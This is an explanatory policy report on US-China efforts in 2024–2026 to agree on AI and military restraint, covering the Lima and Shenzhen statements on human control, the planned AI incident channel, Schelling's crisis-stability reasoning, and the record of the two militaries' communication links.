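# US-China Diplomacy on AI and Military Restraint: Whether Agreement Is Possible and What Failure Would Signal

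## What would a US-China deal on AI or military restraint consist of?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and, along with Russia, have the three largest nuclear arsenals. By early December 2026 they had opened an official AI Dialogue and agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reported an understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that AI should not take major military actions without a human. Neither government had accepted a binding limit on AI or nuclear arms.

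### What a deal could restrain

A deal could cover the military uses of AI, the development of the most capable AI, or nuclear and conventional forces, and a limit on one would not restrict the other two.

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent gave the clearest example of a limit on military uses of AI. He said both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human ...", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule governs how an army uses the AI it already has. Either army could still buy as much AI as it likes for reconnaissance, planning or targeting, as long as a person takes part in the decision to launch.

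Restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would apply earlier, while a company is still building the model. For example, a deal could cap the computing power a developer may use to train a single model. The two governments have not agreed to any such restraint. They plan to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but the plan includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks.

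Limits on nuclear forces usually cap the number of warheads or missiles. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes a 19 November 2026 interview in which Trump said that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether the United States will cut its own by 2,000. Conventional forces are also part of the bargain, because each side fears that precise non-nuclear missiles might destroy its nuclear weapons before it can launch them. A deal that limited only warheads would not address that fear.

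### From a shared statement to an inspected treaty

Agreements also differ in how much they ask a government to give up, from almost nothing to the secrecy of its own bases.

| Kind of agreement | What each government undertakes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | To affirm a principle | The freedom to deny the principle without embarrassment |
| Hotline | To keep a line open and staffed | Very little; it may still choose not to call or answer |
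| Notification duty | To tell the other side about listed events | Secrecy about those events |
| Rule of conduct | To keep its forces to agreed behaviour | Some freedom of manoeuvre |
| Ban on a use | Never to use a weapon or system in a certain way | A military option, perhaps in the middle of a war |
| Numerical limit | To hold no more than an agreed number | The chance to outbuild its rival |
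| Inspected treaty | To accept a limit and let the other side check it | Secrecy about its sites, and the chance to cheat cheaply |

Governments can repeat a shared statement for decades because it requires so little of them. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", in a text published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence in 1985. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion did not breach the pledge, which concerns only nuclear war and does not require governments to take any action.

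A hotline differs from a notification duty in an important way, because it doesn't require either side to call. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 has been compared to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Until the governments settle that, use of the channel remains voluntary.

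Diplomats call hotlines and notification duties confidence-building measures, meaning steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. The memorandum on military crisis communications that the two governments agreed in September to sign is another such measure, going by its description in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures do not have to wait for a larger bargain. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but US officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. Proposals can also come out of Track 2 talks, which are held between scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Participants can try out ideas that neither government wants to propose, though they cannot commit anyone to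 them.

Further up the scale, the formality of an agreement becomes a less reliable guide to the strength of the restraint. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped Cold War arms control, made this point in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted as Schelling, 2005). He described "traffic rules" for patrolling bombers that Washington and Moscow seemed to follow although nobody had written them down. Each side kept its aircraft behind lines that the other could recognise. The two governments had also stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time without a signed agreement. Schelling thought each side held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did, and the same expectation is the main sanction behind a signed treaty.

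Unwritten rules need to be simple, however. Schelling argued that rivals can recognise and keep a limit based on a difference in kind, such as no nuclear weapons at all, far more easily than one based on a difference of degree. In the wording that Bessent reported, "without a human" is a difference in kind, or nearly so, but "major" is a matter of degree, and two armies could easily disagree about what counts as major.

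Numerical limits and inspected treaties depend most on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Without inspection, Washington could not be sure in 1960 that Moscow was observing the moratorium on nuclear tests. Schelling thought it probably was, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. New discoveries can also make an agreement harder to verify. Between two conferences on a test ban, specialists realised that a country could muffle an underground explosion, so a ban that had seemed fairly easy to police looked harder. Negotiators of a limit on AI would have to expect similar discoveries, probably more often.

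### Crisis stability and the fear of surprise attack

To judge whether an agreement makes war less likely, strategists look first at crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first or fears that the other will. An agreement that requires more of governments is not necessarily better at preventing war.

Schelling's account of how this condition fails is still the usual starting point. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the research institute RAND, he asked whether two rational rivals could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The argument reappears as a chapter of his best-known book, *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him.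 Yet each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

A simple version of the model puts numbers on this. Let peace be worth 1 to each side and a war that both start at once be worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gains *h*, and the victim loses *h*. Suppose also that there is a known probability *P* that the rival will attack even though it has no good reason to, through irrationality, misjudgment or accident. The two choices are then worth:

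- waiting: (1 − *P*) − *Ph*
- attacking: (1 − *P*)*h*

Waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so a 20 per cent risk on each side leaves both waiting, and an 80 per cent risk makes both attack. If *h* rises to 0.9, a risk of just over 10 per cent is enough to make both attack. The more a side gains from a surprise attack, the less suspicion it takes to start a war, even if both sides could gain equally from striking first. So even two enemies who distrust each other completely share an interest in making a first strike less rewarding.

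Counterintuitively, fear does not escalate in the model if both sides know the basic risks. Either both already have enough reason to attack, or neither does and both know it. Schelling restored the escalation by adding an imperfect warning system, which can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack over a false alarm, which gives its rival reason to act on weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the risk of attack either levels off or keeps rising.

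Both governments would be safer if both made their military systems less likely to react to a false alarm. An agreement to do so would be very hard to verify, because it would depend partly on future decisions that inspectors cannot observe, such as how long a commander will wait to be sure. Schelling suggested improving the equipment instead. The richer side might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system, since it too would suffer from the enemy's false alarms.

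James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defines arms-race stability as the absence of any incentive to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. His *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one problem on different timescales. A government that fears for its weapons may use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them over months, or build more over years. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered an alert in October 1969 because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned of an American study of a first strike.

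Critics of the concept of crisis stability object that wars come from politics and that misunderstanding about who will shoot first is seldom the main cause. Acton agrees, and claims only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, neither side should feel pressed to fire out of fear that the other is about to. He also faults Cold War analysts for modelling missiles and silos, which they could count, while neglecting bad advice, misperception and poor communication. If he is right, a hotline can improve crisis stability without changing any weapons.

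The strongest agreements can make a crisis worse. A country deters attack only if enough of its missiles survive a first strike to punish the attacker, and too low a ceiling on missiles can leave too few. Schelling therefore warned that concern about surprise attack may call for more missiles rather than fewer. The same concern can justify a ban on weapons that sound purely defensive. In a foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), Schelling recalled how the US defence secretary Robert McNamara persuaded Soviet leaders that defences against ballistic missiles would complement a first strike. A country that had destroyed most of its enemy's missiles would need to stop only the few that were left. That reasoning became the basis for the 1972 treaty that restricted such defences.

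### Forms of no deal

A failure to reach or keep agreed limits can happen in several ways, and they are easy to confuse from outside.

China may refuse to talk. It has traditionally said that it will not negotiate arms control with the United States or Russia until they have made deep cuts in their arsenals. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement at Shenzhen, though nobody yet knows whether he has dropped it.

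Talks may also begin and then collapse, often over issues outside the talks themselves. Chinese and US officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. Under President Joe Biden, the US held three similar meetings with Russia and broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine.

A third possibility is that governments agree on words and do not carry them out, which is the hardest failure to spot because nothing visible happens. The understanding about military AI could fail this way. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. If no order reaches commanders, the two armies will behave as they would have without the understanding, and both presidents will still be able to say that they agreed.

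Finally, a government may keep an agreement for years and then abandon it. The United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 under a clause that required six months' notice. Informal restraint can end faster. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September 1961, two days after announcing that it would.

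## What have the two governments agreed about AI so far?

So far, the two governments have made only the less demanding kind of undertaking on AI. Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, and the American and Chinese readouts of the same meeting often differ. Trump and Xi held three summits between May and November 2026, and after two of them, one government's readout left out the AI agreement.

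### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides made no commitments and issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

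On 16 November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their readouts. The presidents also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not say what that would involve.

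China made the larger concession, because the Lima statement was a new public position for Beijing but repeated existing American policy. A month before the Lima meeting, the Biden administration had forbidden the use of AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Beijing had resisted any public declaration on the subject, and for months it had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks.

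The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system may still scan for incoming missiles, judge whether a warning is real and recommend a response. A president who launched because of a mistaken AI warning would not have violated the statement, since a human would have made the decision. The statement also doesn't cover deployment, which in arms control usually means putting a weapon into service, although GZERO Media described the agreement as covering decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons. The two presidents set up no way to check compliance, arranged no further meeting and said nothing about human control over conventional attacks.

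### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment, a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year.

The two presidents "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI", according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a publication of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, described the same agreement as one to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Neither account gives a date for the talks, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would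 attend.

Reactions at the time varied. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought the summit had helped to put AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina, a Stanford University project, consulted specialists for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. Caution seems the better response, because the plan for talks had no published text.

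By July, however, officials intended to follow the plan with AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relied on Reuters. These would be the first US-China talks on AI under Trump. Former American officials whom Chow interviewed thought the talks would benefit Washington even without commitments, because American officials would learn about China's advances in AI and about its risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

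### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also took part. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, which says that the delegations discussed it. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

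Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, but in both governments the subject had since moved to trade negotiators, who discussed it in New York during their eighth round of economic talks.

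The change has the advantage that Bessent and He meet often and report to their presidents. But it ties AI to tariffs, so a trade dispute could stop the AI talks, much as American arms transfers to Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks that began in 2023. Neither man commands troops, which mattered when Bessent announced an understanding on military AI two months later.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its account late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its own text the next day, and the English version appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' passages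 on AI together, and they match almost clause for clause.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Are the talks already set up? | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
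| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government has not publicly adopted the term. Two days after its text appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", in remarks quoted by Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Xi may have accepted Trump's term in conversation without intending to change official Chinese usage, or the White House may have overstated what he accepted.

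The difference does little harm as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could cause problems if officials disagreed about whether a particular event called for a warning. Superintelligence, as researchers use the term, might exclude every system now in use, while the Chinese wording does not have this problem.

A meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". After 30 November the difference no longer mattered, because a later meeting would fit neither wording. The phrase "next exchange" implies that the governments counted the New York session as an earlier one. But Anadolu Agency reported that the first talks would take place in November, so the number of rounds held so far depends on whether the New York session counts as one.

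Neither text names the officials who will run the AI Dialogue or specifies how often they will meet. Stan called it a regular dialogue, but the published wording commits the two sides only to the next exchange. Both governments agreed "to establish" the channel, so it did not exist when they published their texts.

The omission of armed forces is more important. The Chinese text mentions the planned memorandum on military crisis communications in a paragraph outside the eight numbered items and does not connect it with AI. Bessent suggested that later AI talks could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control. He also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, Anadolu Agency reported. Both governments face these dangers, but he did not mention how their own armed forces might use AI against each other.

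Officials also disagreed publicly about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

Some observers still saw value in the September arrangements. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair description of the aim, but the arrangements had no named officials or timetable, so little had yet been institutionalized.

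### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI Dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised it. Bessent presented the Dialogue and the two new economic boards as parts of a relationship he wanted to base on "balance and reciprocity".

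He said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the governments to exchange best practices on evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

In an exchange of best practices, each side describes how it tests models and remains free to ignore what it hears. Nothing in the remarks would oblige a company to test a model, show the results to the other government or hold back a model that failed. The exchange could still help each government understand the other's warnings if American and Chinese evaluators measured the same dangerous ability in a similar way. The governments would have to decide how much to reveal, since a good test for whether a model can help build a weapon also shows which abilities a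 weapon-builder would need.

The phrase about human judgment was broader than anything in the September texts. Bessent applied it to AI as a whole, not just its military uses. He was due to travel to China with Trump the following week, so the American side evidently arrived in Shenzhen with human control on its agenda.

He also repeated that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Either government should be able to send a prompt warning about an incident involving "its models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By that description, each government would report problems with its own country's AI, but it is unclear whether it could also use the channel to complain about the other side's AI, for example after a cyberattack.

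### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, back from China, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC about an understanding on military AI and described it as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne published, he worded it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
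- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved

These are different promises. A rule about any military decision would cover even a single shot fired by one machine. A rule about major actions would let armies hand smaller ones to AI, and it doesn't define which actions count as major. A rule about launching an operation is narrower still, because once a human has given the order, AI could in principle direct everything that follows. Three hypothetical cases show how much the choice of wording matters.

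| Case | Human involved in "any" military decision | No autonomy in "major" actions | Human involved in launching a "major" operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at an incoming missile | Breach, unless switching the gun to automatic counts as involvement | Probably no breach | No breach |
| A general orders a large raid, and the drones choose their own targets | Breach, unless ordering the raid counts as involvement | Probably a breach | No breach |
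| An AI system starts a large missile attack without an order | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The US Navy's Phalanx gun can already find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot, since a sailor might not have time. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it exempted some systems that defend ships and bases from its special review. If "involved" means that a person approves each shot, a promise about any military decision could rule out weapons such as Phalanx, which the United States has used for decades. It is hard to believe that Trump agreed to that. The narrower versions are more plausible, but they would restrict less. The only act that all three versions clearly forbid is an AI system starting a major attack by itself, which neither high command has an obvious reason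 to want.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who watches a screen and could press a stop button is involved, and so, arguably, is one who approves a list of targets without time to read it. If both governments are serious about the Shenzhen understanding, it extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major conventional operations. But only one of them has stated the understanding, and in looser terms than those used in Lima.

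Reuters's summary varied the wording further, describing a rule for military decisions that "use" AI, which would include a human planner who consults a chatbot. It also mentioned "other safeguards" beyond human involvement, but Bessent did not explain in his quoted remarks what they are. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's quoted remarks, so it is weak evidence of any additional agreement.

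The Chinese readout appeared on the evening of the meeting, a day before Bessent's interview. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, the AI Dialogue or the AI incident channel.

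Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent reported but does not confirm it. The sentence is about AI in general, and the readout presents it as something Xi urged. By contrast, the same readout says the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi had also called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House two months earlier, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He would probably have repeated this in Shenzhen whether or not he and Trump had agreed on anything about their armies.

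No later Chinese statement appears to confirm or dispute Bessent's wording. Silence on one side is not strong evidence that nothing happened. The White House left AI out of its fact sheet in May, yet the talks that the leaders had agreed on took place four months later. But anyone could see whether those talks happened. The Shenzhen understanding has produced no comparable event, and no order to either army has become public.

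The two governments have not published a text on military AI, although they were able to issue a joint declaration with Russia on nuclear risks on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The only public account of the understanding comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had gone to China hoping for progress on human control. Most likely, Trump and Xi each spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, and Bessent presented this as a rule. His account may be accurate. But until Beijing repeats it or the two sides write it down, there is no way to tell whether Xi thinks he accepted a rule about all military decisions, only major ones, or none in particular.

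Bessent did not think rivalry undermined the understanding. He told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported, and argued in the same interview that American companies had to keep their technological lead. Those positions are consistent as long as the understanding governs only how armies use AI. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

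### The Dialogue and the channel in early December

By early December, there was no public sign that the November round of the AI Dialogue had taken place. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes still described it as due. Neither government appears to have announced a date, participants or a result since then. Bessent and He are the obvious people to lead it because they handled AI in New York, but neither government seems to have announced that they will.

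The governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. In September they promised only an "exchange", without specifying who would attend, and Bessent had said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue. If a conversation between the presidents counts, they met the deadline, though specialists may not have compared any methods of testing models. If it does not count, and no unannounced meeting took place, the first dated commitment in the September texts has lapsed without an explanation from either side. Diplomats often miss such dates, so a short delay would not mean much in itself, but a long one would make it harder to take the rest of the September package seriously.

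The AI incident channel is in a similar state. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and in his November speech Bessent repeated that they had agreed but did not say that it was open. EconoTimes observed that public statements do not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's office and He's could already have a private arrangement, and the two men could telephone each other in an emergency, as they could before September. A channel would improve on that only if it were always staffed and both sides knew what a message meant. No public evidence shows that these conditions have been met.

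The leaders' next chance to settle these matters is the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The publicly known agenda includes trade but not AI. In September they extended their tariff truce by two months, ABC News reported. The truce's future now seems likely to depend on the Miami meeting, along with the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, according to AsiaOne.

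Stan reported that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any result on AI would therefore probably have to come from the two leaders' own meeting. It could appear in the action plan they promised in Shenzhen, but Xinhua gave no date for the plan and did not say whether it would cover AI.

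## Do the military channels work when a crisis comes?

The AI incident channel would join the military links that the two governments have built since 1998, and the record of those links is the best guide to how it might perform. They work reasonably well when relations are calm, but China has declined to use them in several crises, sometimes for more than a year. The chief of staff of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) did take American calls in late 2020 and early 2021, when Chinese leaders apparently feared an attack.

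### Who can reach whom

Most of the arrangements are scheduled meetings or written rules. Only a few could carry a message between senior people during a crisis.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Could it carry an urgent message? |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Naval, air force and coast guard officers | No, the officers meet about twice a year |
| Defence telephone link (2008) | Defence chiefs and top officers | Yes, if the other side accepts the call |
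| Memorandum on notice of major military activities (2014) | Defence ministries | Yes, under a 2015 annex on crises that relies on the telephone link |
| Memorandum on Rules of Behavior for air and sea encounters (2014) | Ships' crews and pilots | Only by radio, from one crew to the other |
| Joint staff dialogue (2017) | Officers of the two joint staffs | No, the meetings are scheduled |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group (2020) | Pentagon officials and PLA officers | No, the meetings are scheduled |
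| Calls between regional commanders (2024) | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and a PLA theatre commander | Yes, if the other side accepts the call |

The maritime agreement brings together people who run patrols to review close calls afterward. It set no rules for ships or aircraft and created no emergency line. A session in Honolulu in November 2025 included officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025). The command described the forum as "discussions between operators" about unsafe encounters.

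The defence telephone link is a secure line between the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry. One side proposes a call and the other decides whether to take it, so the link differs from the popular picture of a hotline. Under the 2015 annex, as published by USC's US-China Institute, the ministries should consider non-secure means if the link is unavailable and review "all proposed calls" once a year. Because these passages use the word "should", a ministry that doesn't answer a call breaks no firm promise.

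Under the Rules of Behavior, which are not legally binding, crews should keep a safe distance and announce by radio what they are about to do. The section on aircraft, added in 2015, also says pilots should avoid rude gestures. The advantage of the rules is speed, because crews can follow them without a telephone call. Two pilots a few metres apart cannot wait for instructions from their capitals.

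The newer forums are mostly about how to communicate. In August 2017 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Chinese counterpart, General Fang Fenghui, set up a dialogue between their staffs. American officials said it was meant for crisis mitigation (Garamone, 2017, *U.S., Chinese Military Leaders Sign Agreement to Increase Communication*). The working group on crisis communications met for the first time in October 2020, by video.

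The link between regional commanders is probably the most useful one in a crisis at sea, because they know where their own ships are and can order them to turn round. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video in September 2024 with General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea. Wu then met Paparo in Hawaii. Wong reports in *PLA sends South China Sea commander to US for first time* that the PLA had not sent a Southern Theatre commander to the United States since China shut down military ties more than two years earlier.

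### The record since 2001

Only the maritime agreement existed on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and had met many of China's generals, but he could not get a Chinese official to see him for about 12 hours. The two militaries did not use the maritime agreement until September, when officers held a special meeting on Guam to discuss the collision.

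Later silences lasted much longer.

| Episode | How long the silence lasted | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | About 12 hours before officials met the US ambassador | None for the delay; it blamed the American aircraft for the collision |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | 17 months until the next defence policy talks, 20 until the next maritime talks | The visit violated China's sovereignty |
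| Balloon shot down, February 2023 | 14 months until the defence chiefs next spoke | The American action had spoiled the atmosphere for a call |
| Refusal of a ministers' meeting, November 2024 | About 10 months until the defence chiefs next spoke | US arms sales to Taiwan |

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime meetings, but not the telephone link. The two countries' defence chiefs still met in Cambodia that November.

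The link was therefore still formally open on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call, although people often describe it as unanswered, and its defence ministry publicly gave the reason a few days later. The two governments stayed in contact, and their top diplomats met in Munich two weeks after the balloon came down.

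Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions for his role in buying weapons for the PLA. China now said he would not speak to Austin until Washington lifted them. US officials disagreed with this rationale, and the two men only shook hands at a conference in Singapore in 2023, according to Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*.

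Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks at their California summit in November 2023. Their top officers spoke in December, defence policy officials met in January 2024 and maritime officers met in April. Austin called China's new defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, on 16 April. Robertson reported that, according to a US defence official, China had asked for nothing in return for the exchanges and Washington had offered nothing.

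Seven months after that call, Dong refused to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) quoted no Chinese official. A senior American official said that China had cited arms sales, but he doubted that the reason was sincere. He pointed out that Beijing had given a different reason each time: sanctions, the balloon, Pelosi. Washington had just approved sales to Taiwan worth up to about $2 billion, so the complaint had a real basis. But Austin had only two months left in office, and Dong may have seen little to gain from the meeting.

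This refusal did less damage than the 2022 break because China snubbed the Pentagon but kept some other channels open. Biden and Xi had met in Lima only days earlier, and maritime officers from the two sides held their annual meeting that month.

The PLA did answer American calls in October 2020 and January 2021. American intelligence suggested in October that Chinese leaders feared a US strike around the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called General Li Zuocheng of the PLA's joint staff on 30 October to say that no attack was coming. He called Li again on 8 January, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later told Congress that he had wanted to calm the situation. Nobody can know whether Chinese forces would otherwise have done something dangerous, but Schelling had worried about this kind of danger, in which a government might act because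 it expects to be attacked.

Beijing seems to answer US calls when it is afraid and wants information, but to refuse them when it wants to show anger. A serious crisis would probably produce fear and anger at once. There have been too few cases to tell which would prevail, and the two forces were not shooting at each other in any of them.

The Rules of Behavior have a patchy record of their own. In the two years to autumn 2023, while they were in force, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade. Pentagon officials complained of "reckless" flying, including by a fighter that came within feet of a US bomber. American officials said that the dangerous behaviour towards their forces stopped after Biden and Xi met. But Robertson noted that it continued against the Philippines, a US ally, whose supply boats Chinese ships hit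 with water cannon.

Talking and flight safety probably both improved because of a decision at the top, rather than the talking making the flying safer. Chinese pilots evidently knew how to keep a safe distance and did so once their superiors wanted them to. If so, the rules can help with clumsiness and misunderstanding but do little to restrain a pilot ordered to frighten the other crew.

### Do channels encourage risk-taking?

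The United States and China disagree about what the channels are for. Americans usually see them as a safety measure that both militaries need regardless of their relations. Robertson reported in November 2024 that American officials concede the talks themselves achieve little, but think it important that the world's most powerful militaries speak regularly.

The American case is stronger for emergencies than for routine meetings. Suppose an American and a Chinese destroyer collide at night. Early reports will be incomplete, and each crew will tend to blame the other. An American commander who sees Chinese ships converging needs to know whether they are looking for survivors or preparing to fight. The commander might find out in minutes through a call, even if the two sides disagreed about who caused the collision or whether the American ship should have been there.

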